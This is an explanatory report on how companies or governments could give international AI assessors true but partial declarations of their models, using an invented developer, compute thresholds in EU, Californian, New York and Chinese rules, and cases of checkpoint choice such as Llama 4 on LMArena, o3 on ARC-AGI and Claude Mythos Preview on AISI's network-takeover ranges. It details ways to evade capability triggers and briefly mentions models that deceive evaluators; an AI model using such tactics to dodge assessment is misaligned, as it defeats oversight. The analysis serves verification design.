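# Selective Declaration of AI Models and Training Runs to International Assessors

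## What would a country or company declare to an international AI assessor?

Selective declaration is the practice of giving an outside body a true but partial account of what one possesses. In artificial intelligence, a *declaration* would be a formal statement of the models, training runs and computing sites that a company or government has. It would go to an *assessor*, a body that tests AI systems under an international agreement and judges whether any of them has become too capable. No international body can currently demand such a declaration. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also start from what a state declares, as do chemical weapons inspectors. Both have dealt with states that left things out.

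An assessor can test only the systems it is shown or finds itself, so the party being assessed influences the result before testing begins. How much influence it has depends on what a developer of frontier models (the most capable ones) keeps on its servers, which is usually much more than the product its customers see.

### A developer with two lineages

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's output. A *training run* is one continuous use of computing power to create a model or to train an existing one further. Engineers usually measure a run's size in *FLOP*, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. During the run they save copies of the weights, partly so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work. Each copy is a *checkpoint*, and anyone who has one can run it as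 a model in its own right.

Larkfield, an invented developer, trains a model on text and computer code using 20,000 chips for 45 days. Each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Forty-five days is about 3.9 million seconds, so the run uses 20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.9 × 10⁶, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It produces a base model, Alder-0, which continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Larkfield then does *post-training*, a series of shorter runs on example answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results that teach the model to carry out requests, use tools and refuse some things. Post-training turns Alder-0 into Alder-1, Larkfield's public chat assistant. A further run, focused mainly on programming, produces Alder-2, the next planned release.

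In another building, Larkfield trains Birch-0 on 50,000 chips for 60 days, using about 10²⁶ FLOP. It then post-trains Birch-0 on long software and research tasks to produce Birch-1, which only Larkfield's own engineers use. Birch-2 is a copy of Birch-1 that Larkfield trained further on classified material for its country's defence ministry.

A *model lineage* is a base model and everything that developers derive from it by further training, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or merging (combining the weights of several models into one). Larkfield has two lineages, Alder and Birch. If it trained an Alder assistant on Birch-1's answers, that assistant would belong to both. The scores below are fictional, like the company, and represent results on some agreed 100-point scale of dangerous ability.

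| Checkpoint | FLOP in the run that made it | Use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-0 | 3 × 10²⁵ | base model | 20 |
| Alder-1 | 1 × 10²⁴ | public assistant | 40 |
| Alder-2 | 5 × 10²⁴ | next release | 55 |
| Birch-0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | base model | 35 |
| Birch-1 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Larkfield's own research | 70 |
| Birch-2 | 5 × 10²⁴ | defence ministry | 75 |

Birch-0 used more computing power than all the other checkpoints combined, but it scores below the public assistant because nobody has yet trained it to do tasks.

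### Correct and incomplete

A declaration is *correct* if what the party declared is as described, and *complete* if the party left out nothing it should have declared.

Suppose an agreement obliges Larkfield to declare all six checkpoints and requires development to stop at a score of 60. Larkfield declares only the Alder lineage, with its three checkpoints, its three runs and the site where they took place, and gives the assessor Alder-1 to test. The assessor finds that the logs match the chips' records, confirms that the weights are the ones Larkfield sells access to, and measures a score of 40. Every line of the declaration is accurate, and an official who reads the findings would reasonably conclude that Larkfield is well below the limit. But Larkfield has two systems that score above 60, and the declaration accounts for only 3.6 × 10²⁵ of the 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP it used, about 22 per cent.

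A little notation shows why this error runs in one direction. Let *M* be everything the rules require a party to declare, *D* what it actually declared, and *T* what the assessor tested, so that *T* lies within *D* and *D* within *M*. Correctness concerns each member of *D* separately. Completeness requires that *D* equal *M*. The limit depends on the highest score anywhere in *M*, and the highest score in a part can never exceed the highest score in the whole:

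max score in *T* ≤ max score in *M*

Leaving something out can therefore only lower the result or leave it unchanged. More careful testing of Alder-1 does not help, since it only makes the assessor surer of the number 40. To check that a declaration is complete, an assessor needs information beyond the declared items. One way to get it is compute accounting, which checks whether the declared uses add up to all the work a computing site could have done.

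Larkfield could get the same comfortable result by three routes. It could choose **which lineages to list**, declaring Alder and omitting Birch. It could list both and choose **which checkpoint to hand over**, offering Birch-0, which scored 35. The weights would be genuine, but the assessor would learn very little about what Larkfield's engineers use every day. Or it could choose **which programmes to treat as outside the rules**, arguing that Birch-2 is military work and perhaps that Birch-1 is too closely tied to it to show. If a party lists a lineage but offers an early checkpoint, the assessor at least knows what to ask for next, whereas it has nothing to ask about if the lineage is unlisted. If a party calls a programme military, the dispute becomes one about law rather than evidence, and a government has more latitude than a company because it writes the secrecy rules itself.

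### Why anyone would leave something out

A party that declares a model gives up some secrecy, and it can also lose the whole programme if the agreement includes a *capability trigger*, a measured level of ability at which development must stop or slow. Companies already set similar thresholds for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted twelve developers with published safety policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help with biological weapons. A developer that sets its own threshold controls what happens next, but under an international trigger that control would pass to others. By declaring Birch-1, Larkfield would risk a halt to the lineage that used more than three quarters of its computing, perhaps while a competitor abroad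 carried on.

No country or company has yet had to suspend a model because of an international assessment, but one case hints at how disruptive that could be. Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. Governments also worry that a suspension would let a rival get ahead. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay arguing for a slowdown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A government that sees its rival this way will be slow to declare a system whose score could stop only its own side.

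Many omissions would have innocent causes. A list of training runs with their sizes and dates amounts to a company's product plan, and few firms would want it widely shared. Firms would also have security reasons, since every extra copy of a model's weights could be stolen, and even its answers are useful to a rival that wants to distil them. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The Straits Times reported that China called the charge groundless.

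It can also be unclear what counts as a model or a training run. Two honest lawyers could disagree about whether Larkfield has to declare a run that it abandoned after nine days, each weekly save of a model, or the version of Alder-1 that a bank adapted for its own staff. Some developers will also not know everything they have to declare. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments, loses staff and buys smaller firms may have no single record of its own models, and a government would have to collect such records from companies it only partly controls. An assessor that finds an undeclared model therefore knows that the declaration was incomplete, but does not yet know why.

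### Who examines frontier models now

In late November 2026, outside examination of frontier models is national, European or private, and its legal footing varies a great deal.

National institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements, so they see only what developers agree to share. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of certain very large general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can request documents and access to models, and can evaluate models itself. These powers apply only to models the Act covers and only where EU law applies.

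The newest arrangement is a White House accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so an auditor who suspects that a company has an undisclosed Birch has no legal power to demand to see it. Some developers have also promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company.

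The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first thematic brief in September. The panel collects evidence and advises governments but does not test companies' models.

### What governments have only proposed

The closest thing to a plan for an international assessor is a short political statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026. By the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. They ask UN member states to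 explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds. *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) quotes these clauses and reports the support of the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

None of those clauses calls for a company or a state to list its models. Access for evaluators would determine how deeply they could examine Alder-1 but would not reveal that Birch exists. Verification could in time include a duty to declare, but governments would first have to negotiate one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Nor does it openly call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other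 nations in call for control*. So the trigger that makes selective declaration tempting is only an idea in the Call. The first signatories also did not include the countries that matter most for a duty to declare. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent.

The US and China have a separate channel for discussing AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, both governments formally announced the dialogue and a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On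 AI* (2026) includes both governments' announcements. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China calls it an "AI" dialogue, but both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in or by November.

An exchange of views obliges neither side to declare or submit anything. A commentary in The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), objected that the two governments have not agreed on what counts as an incident and that their channel involves no verification. That seems right as far as assessment goes. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in The Straits Times that the incident line can work without strategic trust because it rests on vulnerabilities that both sides share. This is a good argument for crisis calls, but it does not apply to declarations, because each side would have to believe that the other's list was complete.

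In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries would share methods, but each would still choose which of its own models to test.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. According to VOA, Trump has also declared that the United States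 opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the promised November round of the dialogue. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November for that round and that preparations were under way within the trade consultations. No other outlet is known to have given the date. Caixin's commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No report has surfaced that the round took place or produced anything.

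## Which models and training runs can be left off a declaration?

Whoever writes the definitions decides what goes into *M*, the set of things a party must declare. If an agreement covers only models on public sale, Larkfield can omit Birch-1 and Birch-2, receive a score of 40, and still file a correct and complete declaration, so even a careful assessor would find no mistake in it.

No international text defines a covered model yet. The closest equivalents are rules in the EU, California, New York and China that set out when a developer must give information to a regulator. Treaty negotiators would probably borrow wording from these rules, though it fits an inventory for foreign assessors only loosely because lawmakers wrote it for a different purpose.

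### Four sets of rules

The EU AI Act applies to *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks competently and be built into other firms' products. Its definition of these models excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the Act does not cover purely military work. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

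A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, because they allocate computing power well in advance. A notification can therefore be due before the model is finished. The notification includes the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and the method behind the estimate.

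The European Commission's guidelines define a single model broadly. A model starts with the large pre-training run and includes whatever its developer does to it afterwards. An outside firm that modifies it becomes responsible for a model of its own only if it changes the original significantly. The Commission's indicator for this is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses less than that, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, but the Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

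Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories write a safety framework for the models they are developing, selling or using. They run light evaluations at set points during development and a full risk assessment before release.

A signatory to the EU Code of Practice may do less for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. It can skip independent outside evaluation, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which lists comparable benchmark results as part of the test for whether a model is similarly safe. It can also skip publishing summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* imagined a company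 training three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) at the same time, and showing that Opus, the largest, was safe before applying similar protections to Sonnet. This saves duplicate work when the largest model is the most capable. But an assessor that adopted the clause would be relying on the developer's own comparison, and two models with similar general benchmark results can differ widely in one dangerous skill if the developer trained only one of them for it.

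California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher. The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The FLOP total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Developers publish a report when they deploy a model, that is, make it available to a third party. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to carry out the law, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

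New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the law, and its definition of a frontier model now matches California's almost word for word. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not its models, so an official would learn nothing about Birch from Larkfield's statement.

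In China, a firm's duties depend mainly on whether it offers generative AI to mainland users as a public service, Poe Zhao, an analyst and founder of Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express. If it does, regulators can require filings and security assessments before launch and can inspect training data and algorithms. Zhao added that releasing a model's weights for anyone to download may not clearly count as a public service. A newer Chinese framework asks developers to validate safety during training and lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk, but it is only guidance.

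| Rules | What brings a model in | Later training | Models used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale or supply in the EU; systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Same model if the developer does it; an outsider takes on duties above one third of the original compute | Covered if essential to a product or service, or if they affect people's rights in the EU |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Added to the total | Large developers send risk summaries |
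| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and a link to New York | Added to the total | Large developers send risk summaries |
| China | A service to the public in mainland China | Regulators can inspect training behind a public service | Outside the binding service rules |

### Further training under a new name

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calls the result a new model. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP per run, the developer has nothing to declare, because both runs fall below it. If the rule counts by lineage, adding up all the training that went into the same weights, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the model is covered. A per-run rule therefore gives developers a reason to split training into smaller runs. California and New York avoid this by adding the runs together.

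The base model alone used eight times the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so giving the further-trained model a new name would not help its developer. The result can be different when an outside firm does the further training. If the firm used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be half the original compute, well above the one-third indicator. If it used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 31 per cent, and by that indicator the firm would have no obligations to the Commission, even though its modification alone used two and a half times the Act's threshold. The original and further training would then total 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to make the result a frontier model in California.

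The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. A relative threshold is a fair way to decide which firms should have legal duties, but it works badly for an inventory, which has to include the modified model regardless of who made it.

An international agreement could close this gap by requiring each entry to name its parent model and give the total compute used since the start of the lineage. But developers and their customers adapt models constantly, and declaring every version, including each bank's customer-service model, would produce too many entries. Negotiators would need to set a threshold, such as a percentage of the lineage's compute, and count compute from the last declared version so that a series of small runs could not all go undeclared. A percentage threshold could still miss important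 changes. In Larkfield's invented figures, the post-training that raised Alder's score from 20 to 40 used only about 3 per cent as much compute as the base run.

### Distilled and merged descendants

Distillation defeats both ways of counting. Take the model above, with its lineage total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and use it as a teacher. The developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), some of which the teacher wrote. For many language models the Commission accepts the approximation

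*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. This gives 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission also counts the compute used to generate any private synthetic data, including examples the developer threw away. If the teacher model that generated the data has a trillion parameters and wrote a trillion tokens, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations. But it does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

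| What is counted | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Further training | 4 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Base run and further training together | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |
| Student's own training | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Student's training and the teacher's writing | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no |

SB 53's compute total includes later modifications to an earlier model, but the student starts from fresh weights, so the most natural reading is that its total starts at zero. Training the student took about 3 per cent of the teacher's compute. Distillation aims to bring the student close to the teacher's ability, though how close it gets depends on the data and the task.

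Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would push it over 10²⁶, but the total would then be a poor measure of what the student learned from its teacher. A student that learned almost everything from its teacher would have nearly the same total as one that saw a few thousand answers and learned almost nothing. The web is also full of text written by chatbots, so without an exclusion for publicly accessible synthetic data, nearly every new model would count as some chatbot's descendant. The Commission excludes this data partly because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

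An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The final version adopted California's definition instead, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reported. At Larkfield's 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the student model above would need about 2.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $5.3 million, just over the old threshold. At $1.50 it would cost $4 million and fall below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold exempts more capable models.

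A more robust rule would require anyone who deliberately trains a model on a covered model's outputs to declare the new model, whatever its size. The assessor could then decide from a quick test whether to look further. This rule would burden many small firms whose products are harmless. The duty to declare would have to fall on the new model's maker, because outsiders can train a model on a public chatbot's outputs without its owner's knowledge.

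When a developer merges models, the Commission includes the compute used to train all of them. If two of those models are versions of the same base, which took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, counting the base twice would bring the total to more than 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer can avoid this by counting each training run once, provided it kept a record of what each model was built from.

### Models that never leave the building

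A developer's most capable model may be unreleased. The California and New York laws both account for this by requiring large developers to explain how they review risks before using a frontier model extensively in-house, and how they secure unreleased weights.

These laws would do little to help outsiders learn how far such a model is ahead of the released ones. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model, and use by its own staff alone does not count as deployment.

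The EU does cover some internal use. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Larkfield's engineers use Birch-1 for research. Whether that use is essential to Alder, the assistant Larkfield sells, would depend on how much of Alder the engineers could have built without Birch-1, and Larkfield would make the initial judgment itself.

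California and New York require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. The summaries are normally due every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it. These summaries are probably the closest thing in American law to a declaration of internal systems. They describe risks rather than list models, though, so Larkfield could write about its internal models in general without saying how many it has.

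An agreement would cover Birch-1 if developers had to declare a model when they finished its main training run, or at the latest when their staff started using it, instead of at release. Developers would resist this rule more than any other here, because it would expose the plans they guard most closely. Governments could ask for less at first, perhaps only a lineage name, a FLOP total, dates and a site, and leave weights and test results until the assessor has a reason to want them.

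### Subsidiaries, partners and other countries

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computing power on it. Suppose a parent company does a base run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its subsidiary does 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training. The combined training exceeds the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used that much computing power itself. SB 53 adds affiliates together when it measures revenue but does not mention them in the compute test. A court might well reject this reading. New York's Act largely avoids the problem by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

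When one firm builds a model for another, the EU places the provider's duties on the firm that puts the model on the market. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution, a customer who builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. That customer then has the provider's duties but may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

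Developers do not have to declare a model to the European Commission if they keep it out of Europe entirely. They have sometimes delayed releasing new models in the EU and UK, or not released them there at all, according to a June 2026 GovAI report.

Control would be a better test than location for deciding what a company must declare. A company would declare every model that it or any firm it controls has trained, in any country, along with models that others trained on its behalf. Models from joint ventures would then appear on two declarations, which an assessor could compare. The harder problem is that a subsidiary abroad may be subject to secrecy laws that forbid the disclosure, and governments would disagree about whose rules come first.

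### Abandoned and research runs

Larkfield once abandoned a run after nine days. If it used the 50,000 chips that later trained Birch-0, the run used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, already above the EU's presumption threshold, and the last checkpoint would still work as a model. A planned-compute rule covers this case because the duty arises when the run begins. The EU has such a rule for models intended for its market, and SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts a run intended to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. An assessor would also need a closing notice stating when the run stopped and whether the developer deleted, stored or reused the weights. Developers would have to disclose plans they later abandoned and file more paperwork for failed runs.

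Research exemptions are harder to police because they depend on what the developer means to do with a model. A developer can treat a model as a research project and, a month later, give the same weights to 2,000 engineers as a research assistant. The EU exempts models used for research before they reach the market. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

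A higher compute threshold can protect small research projects, which lawmakers have good reason to do, without anyone having to judge intentions. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft suggested 10²² FLOP as a mark of a general-purpose model and the final version uses 10²³. The Commission explained that its earlier examples below 10²³ were research models from non-commercial groups, which it did not think the Act should cover.

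A blanket exemption for research could also let a large training run go undeclared. If Larkfield could treat a fifth of its 50,000 chips as research and report nothing about them, it would have about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of unreported compute every 90 days. Compute accounting alone could not rule out a large secret run at that site, however good the records for the other chips were.

### How far a compute threshold can be trusted

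Lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can estimate training compute in advance and outsiders may be able to check it. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It also allows developers' estimates to be off by 30 per cent, so a developer whose run used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ in good faith and not notify anyone. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it knows the model exists.

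In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that the size of a pre-training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk. They expect future agreements may also have to cover post-training and inference, the computing a model uses to answer. They also warn that distributed training, which lets several data centres work as one, could spread a large run over many small sites. A treaty with a per-site threshold would miss such a run, even if every site kept accurate records.

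California's law requires its Department of Technology to advise, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders could verify this. Outside verification matters most for an international agreement, but it is difficult for distilled models because their weights do not include a list of the models they were distilled from.

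One way to limit the damage from a badly placed threshold is to use a low one for listing models and to choose which to examine closely by their measured ability. A listing floor of 10²⁴ FLOP would include the distilled student above. But it is only ten times the level at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose, so the list would also contain many ordinary commercial models. Companies might accept that if an entry took an hour to write, but probably not if they had to hand over weights for each one.

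## How much does the choice of checkpoint change the result?

Once a lineage is on the list, someone still has to choose which version of it the assessor tests. A developer has many to choose from because it keeps changing a model during post-training and can also vary how much computing the model uses on each answer. Between 2024 and 2026, outside testers measured two versions of the same model on several occasions, and the results often differed a great deal. No international assessor took part, and the developers mostly wanted high scores, but a developer that wanted a low score could likewise choose a version that scored poorly.

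### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, runs a leaderboard for chatbots. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A chatbot that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of their contests, excluding ties.

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The launch announcement claimed a score of 1417 on LMArena, but for an "experimental chat version" that was not the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The software developer Simon Willison copied both statements to his blog (Willison 2025).

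LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to an X post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

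Meta broke no explicit rule, since LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But Meta did not say that the score did not apply to the free model. If the entry had been a declaration, it would have been correct but could still have misled a reader about the model that people were using.

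### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena let developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels before a model appeared on the leaderboard, and did not require them to publish the scores. From January to March 2025 the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta variants on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

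The researchers could not see the private scores, so their count shows that Meta could pick a favourable variant but not how much it gained. To estimate the possible gain, they submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger Aya model that had done about equally well on internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

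LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that any developer could submit variants and that its rules had been public since March 2024. It also correctly noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies, each about 20 points either way, overlapped. The gap between the larger models is better evidence of a real difference, though their margins also meet.

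LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagreed most sharply over a simulation of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues gave inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that its size depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. LMArena's own simulation gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50 to about 52 per cent. LMArena also said the advantage disappears as new visitors vote.

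A technical note on LMArena's side of the dispute, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains why the estimates differ. A variant can rank first because its voters happened to favor it or because it is better. Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck. The note does not treat a real difference in quality as a problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

That defence is reasonable for a leaderboard, whose users benefit when a developer releases its best variant. LMArena also replied on X that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison found that reply disappointing, because developers could still pick the best of dozens of variants and leave the other scores unpublished. Both sides had something at stake, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Real differences between variants are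 the larger worry for an assessor, though, because fresh tests do not remove them.

### o3 before and after release

OpenAI showed an early version of its o3 model in December 2024 and released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested both on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that the early version scored 76 per cent with limited computing and 88 per cent with about 172 times as much. It reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that the released model scored 41 per cent on its low setting and 53 per cent on medium.

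An assessor with a trigger at 60 per cent would have passed both settings of the released o3 and stopped both settings of the preview. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two were different models. It had tuned the released one for chat and products and gave it less computing power per answer. The preview's training also included 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so part of its lead may have come from practice on similar puzzles. These causes are hard to separate, and an assessor who received only the released model would not know about any of them.

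ARC Prize also tested the released o3 on its high setting, but the model returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82 per cent of those right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because too few tasks were completed, and warned that the tasks that finished first tended to be easier, so the sample was biased even though nobody had selected it.

A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI claimed more than 25 per cent for o3 in December, and Epoch measured about 10 per cent in April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported that OpenAI's research chief had tied the higher figure to "aggressive" computing settings. The test had also changed, from 180 problems to 290, and Epoch suggested that this might explain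 part of the difference, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The FrontierMath gap is therefore weaker evidence than the ARC-AGI one, but both suggest that an agreement has to specify the computing allowed per answer as well as the checkpoint.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to what an international assessor would face, because a government body was testing for a dangerous ability. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has no active defenders. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

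Anthropic gave AISI a checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview to test before deployment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this checkpoint completed the whole attack in one simulation, "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI received later, completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed both before. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

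Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined completions of "The Last Ones" about 18 per cent of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result makes luck a less likely explanation. The choice of checkpoint also affected the comparison with other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the older Mythos checkpoint but half as many as the newer one.

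Nothing suggests that Anthropic held back a stronger checkpoint to get a better result. Testing takes time and developers keep training, so an assessor that tests before release will often see a version that is already out of date. A developer that wanted a low score could offer an early checkpoint and blame the schedule, and the assessor would struggle to tell whether that was true.

### The lowest of ten

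A developer with several results wants to show the highest on a leaderboard but the lowest under a capability trigger, and testing noise helps it in both cases.

Suppose Larkfield finishes a new model, Alder-3, whose true score is 63, and that the agreement's trigger is 60. Each test gives a slightly different result. Assume that the results follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around 63 with a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance that a single test falls below the trigger is

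P(score < 60) = Φ((60 − 63) / 4) = Φ(−0.75) ≈ 0.23

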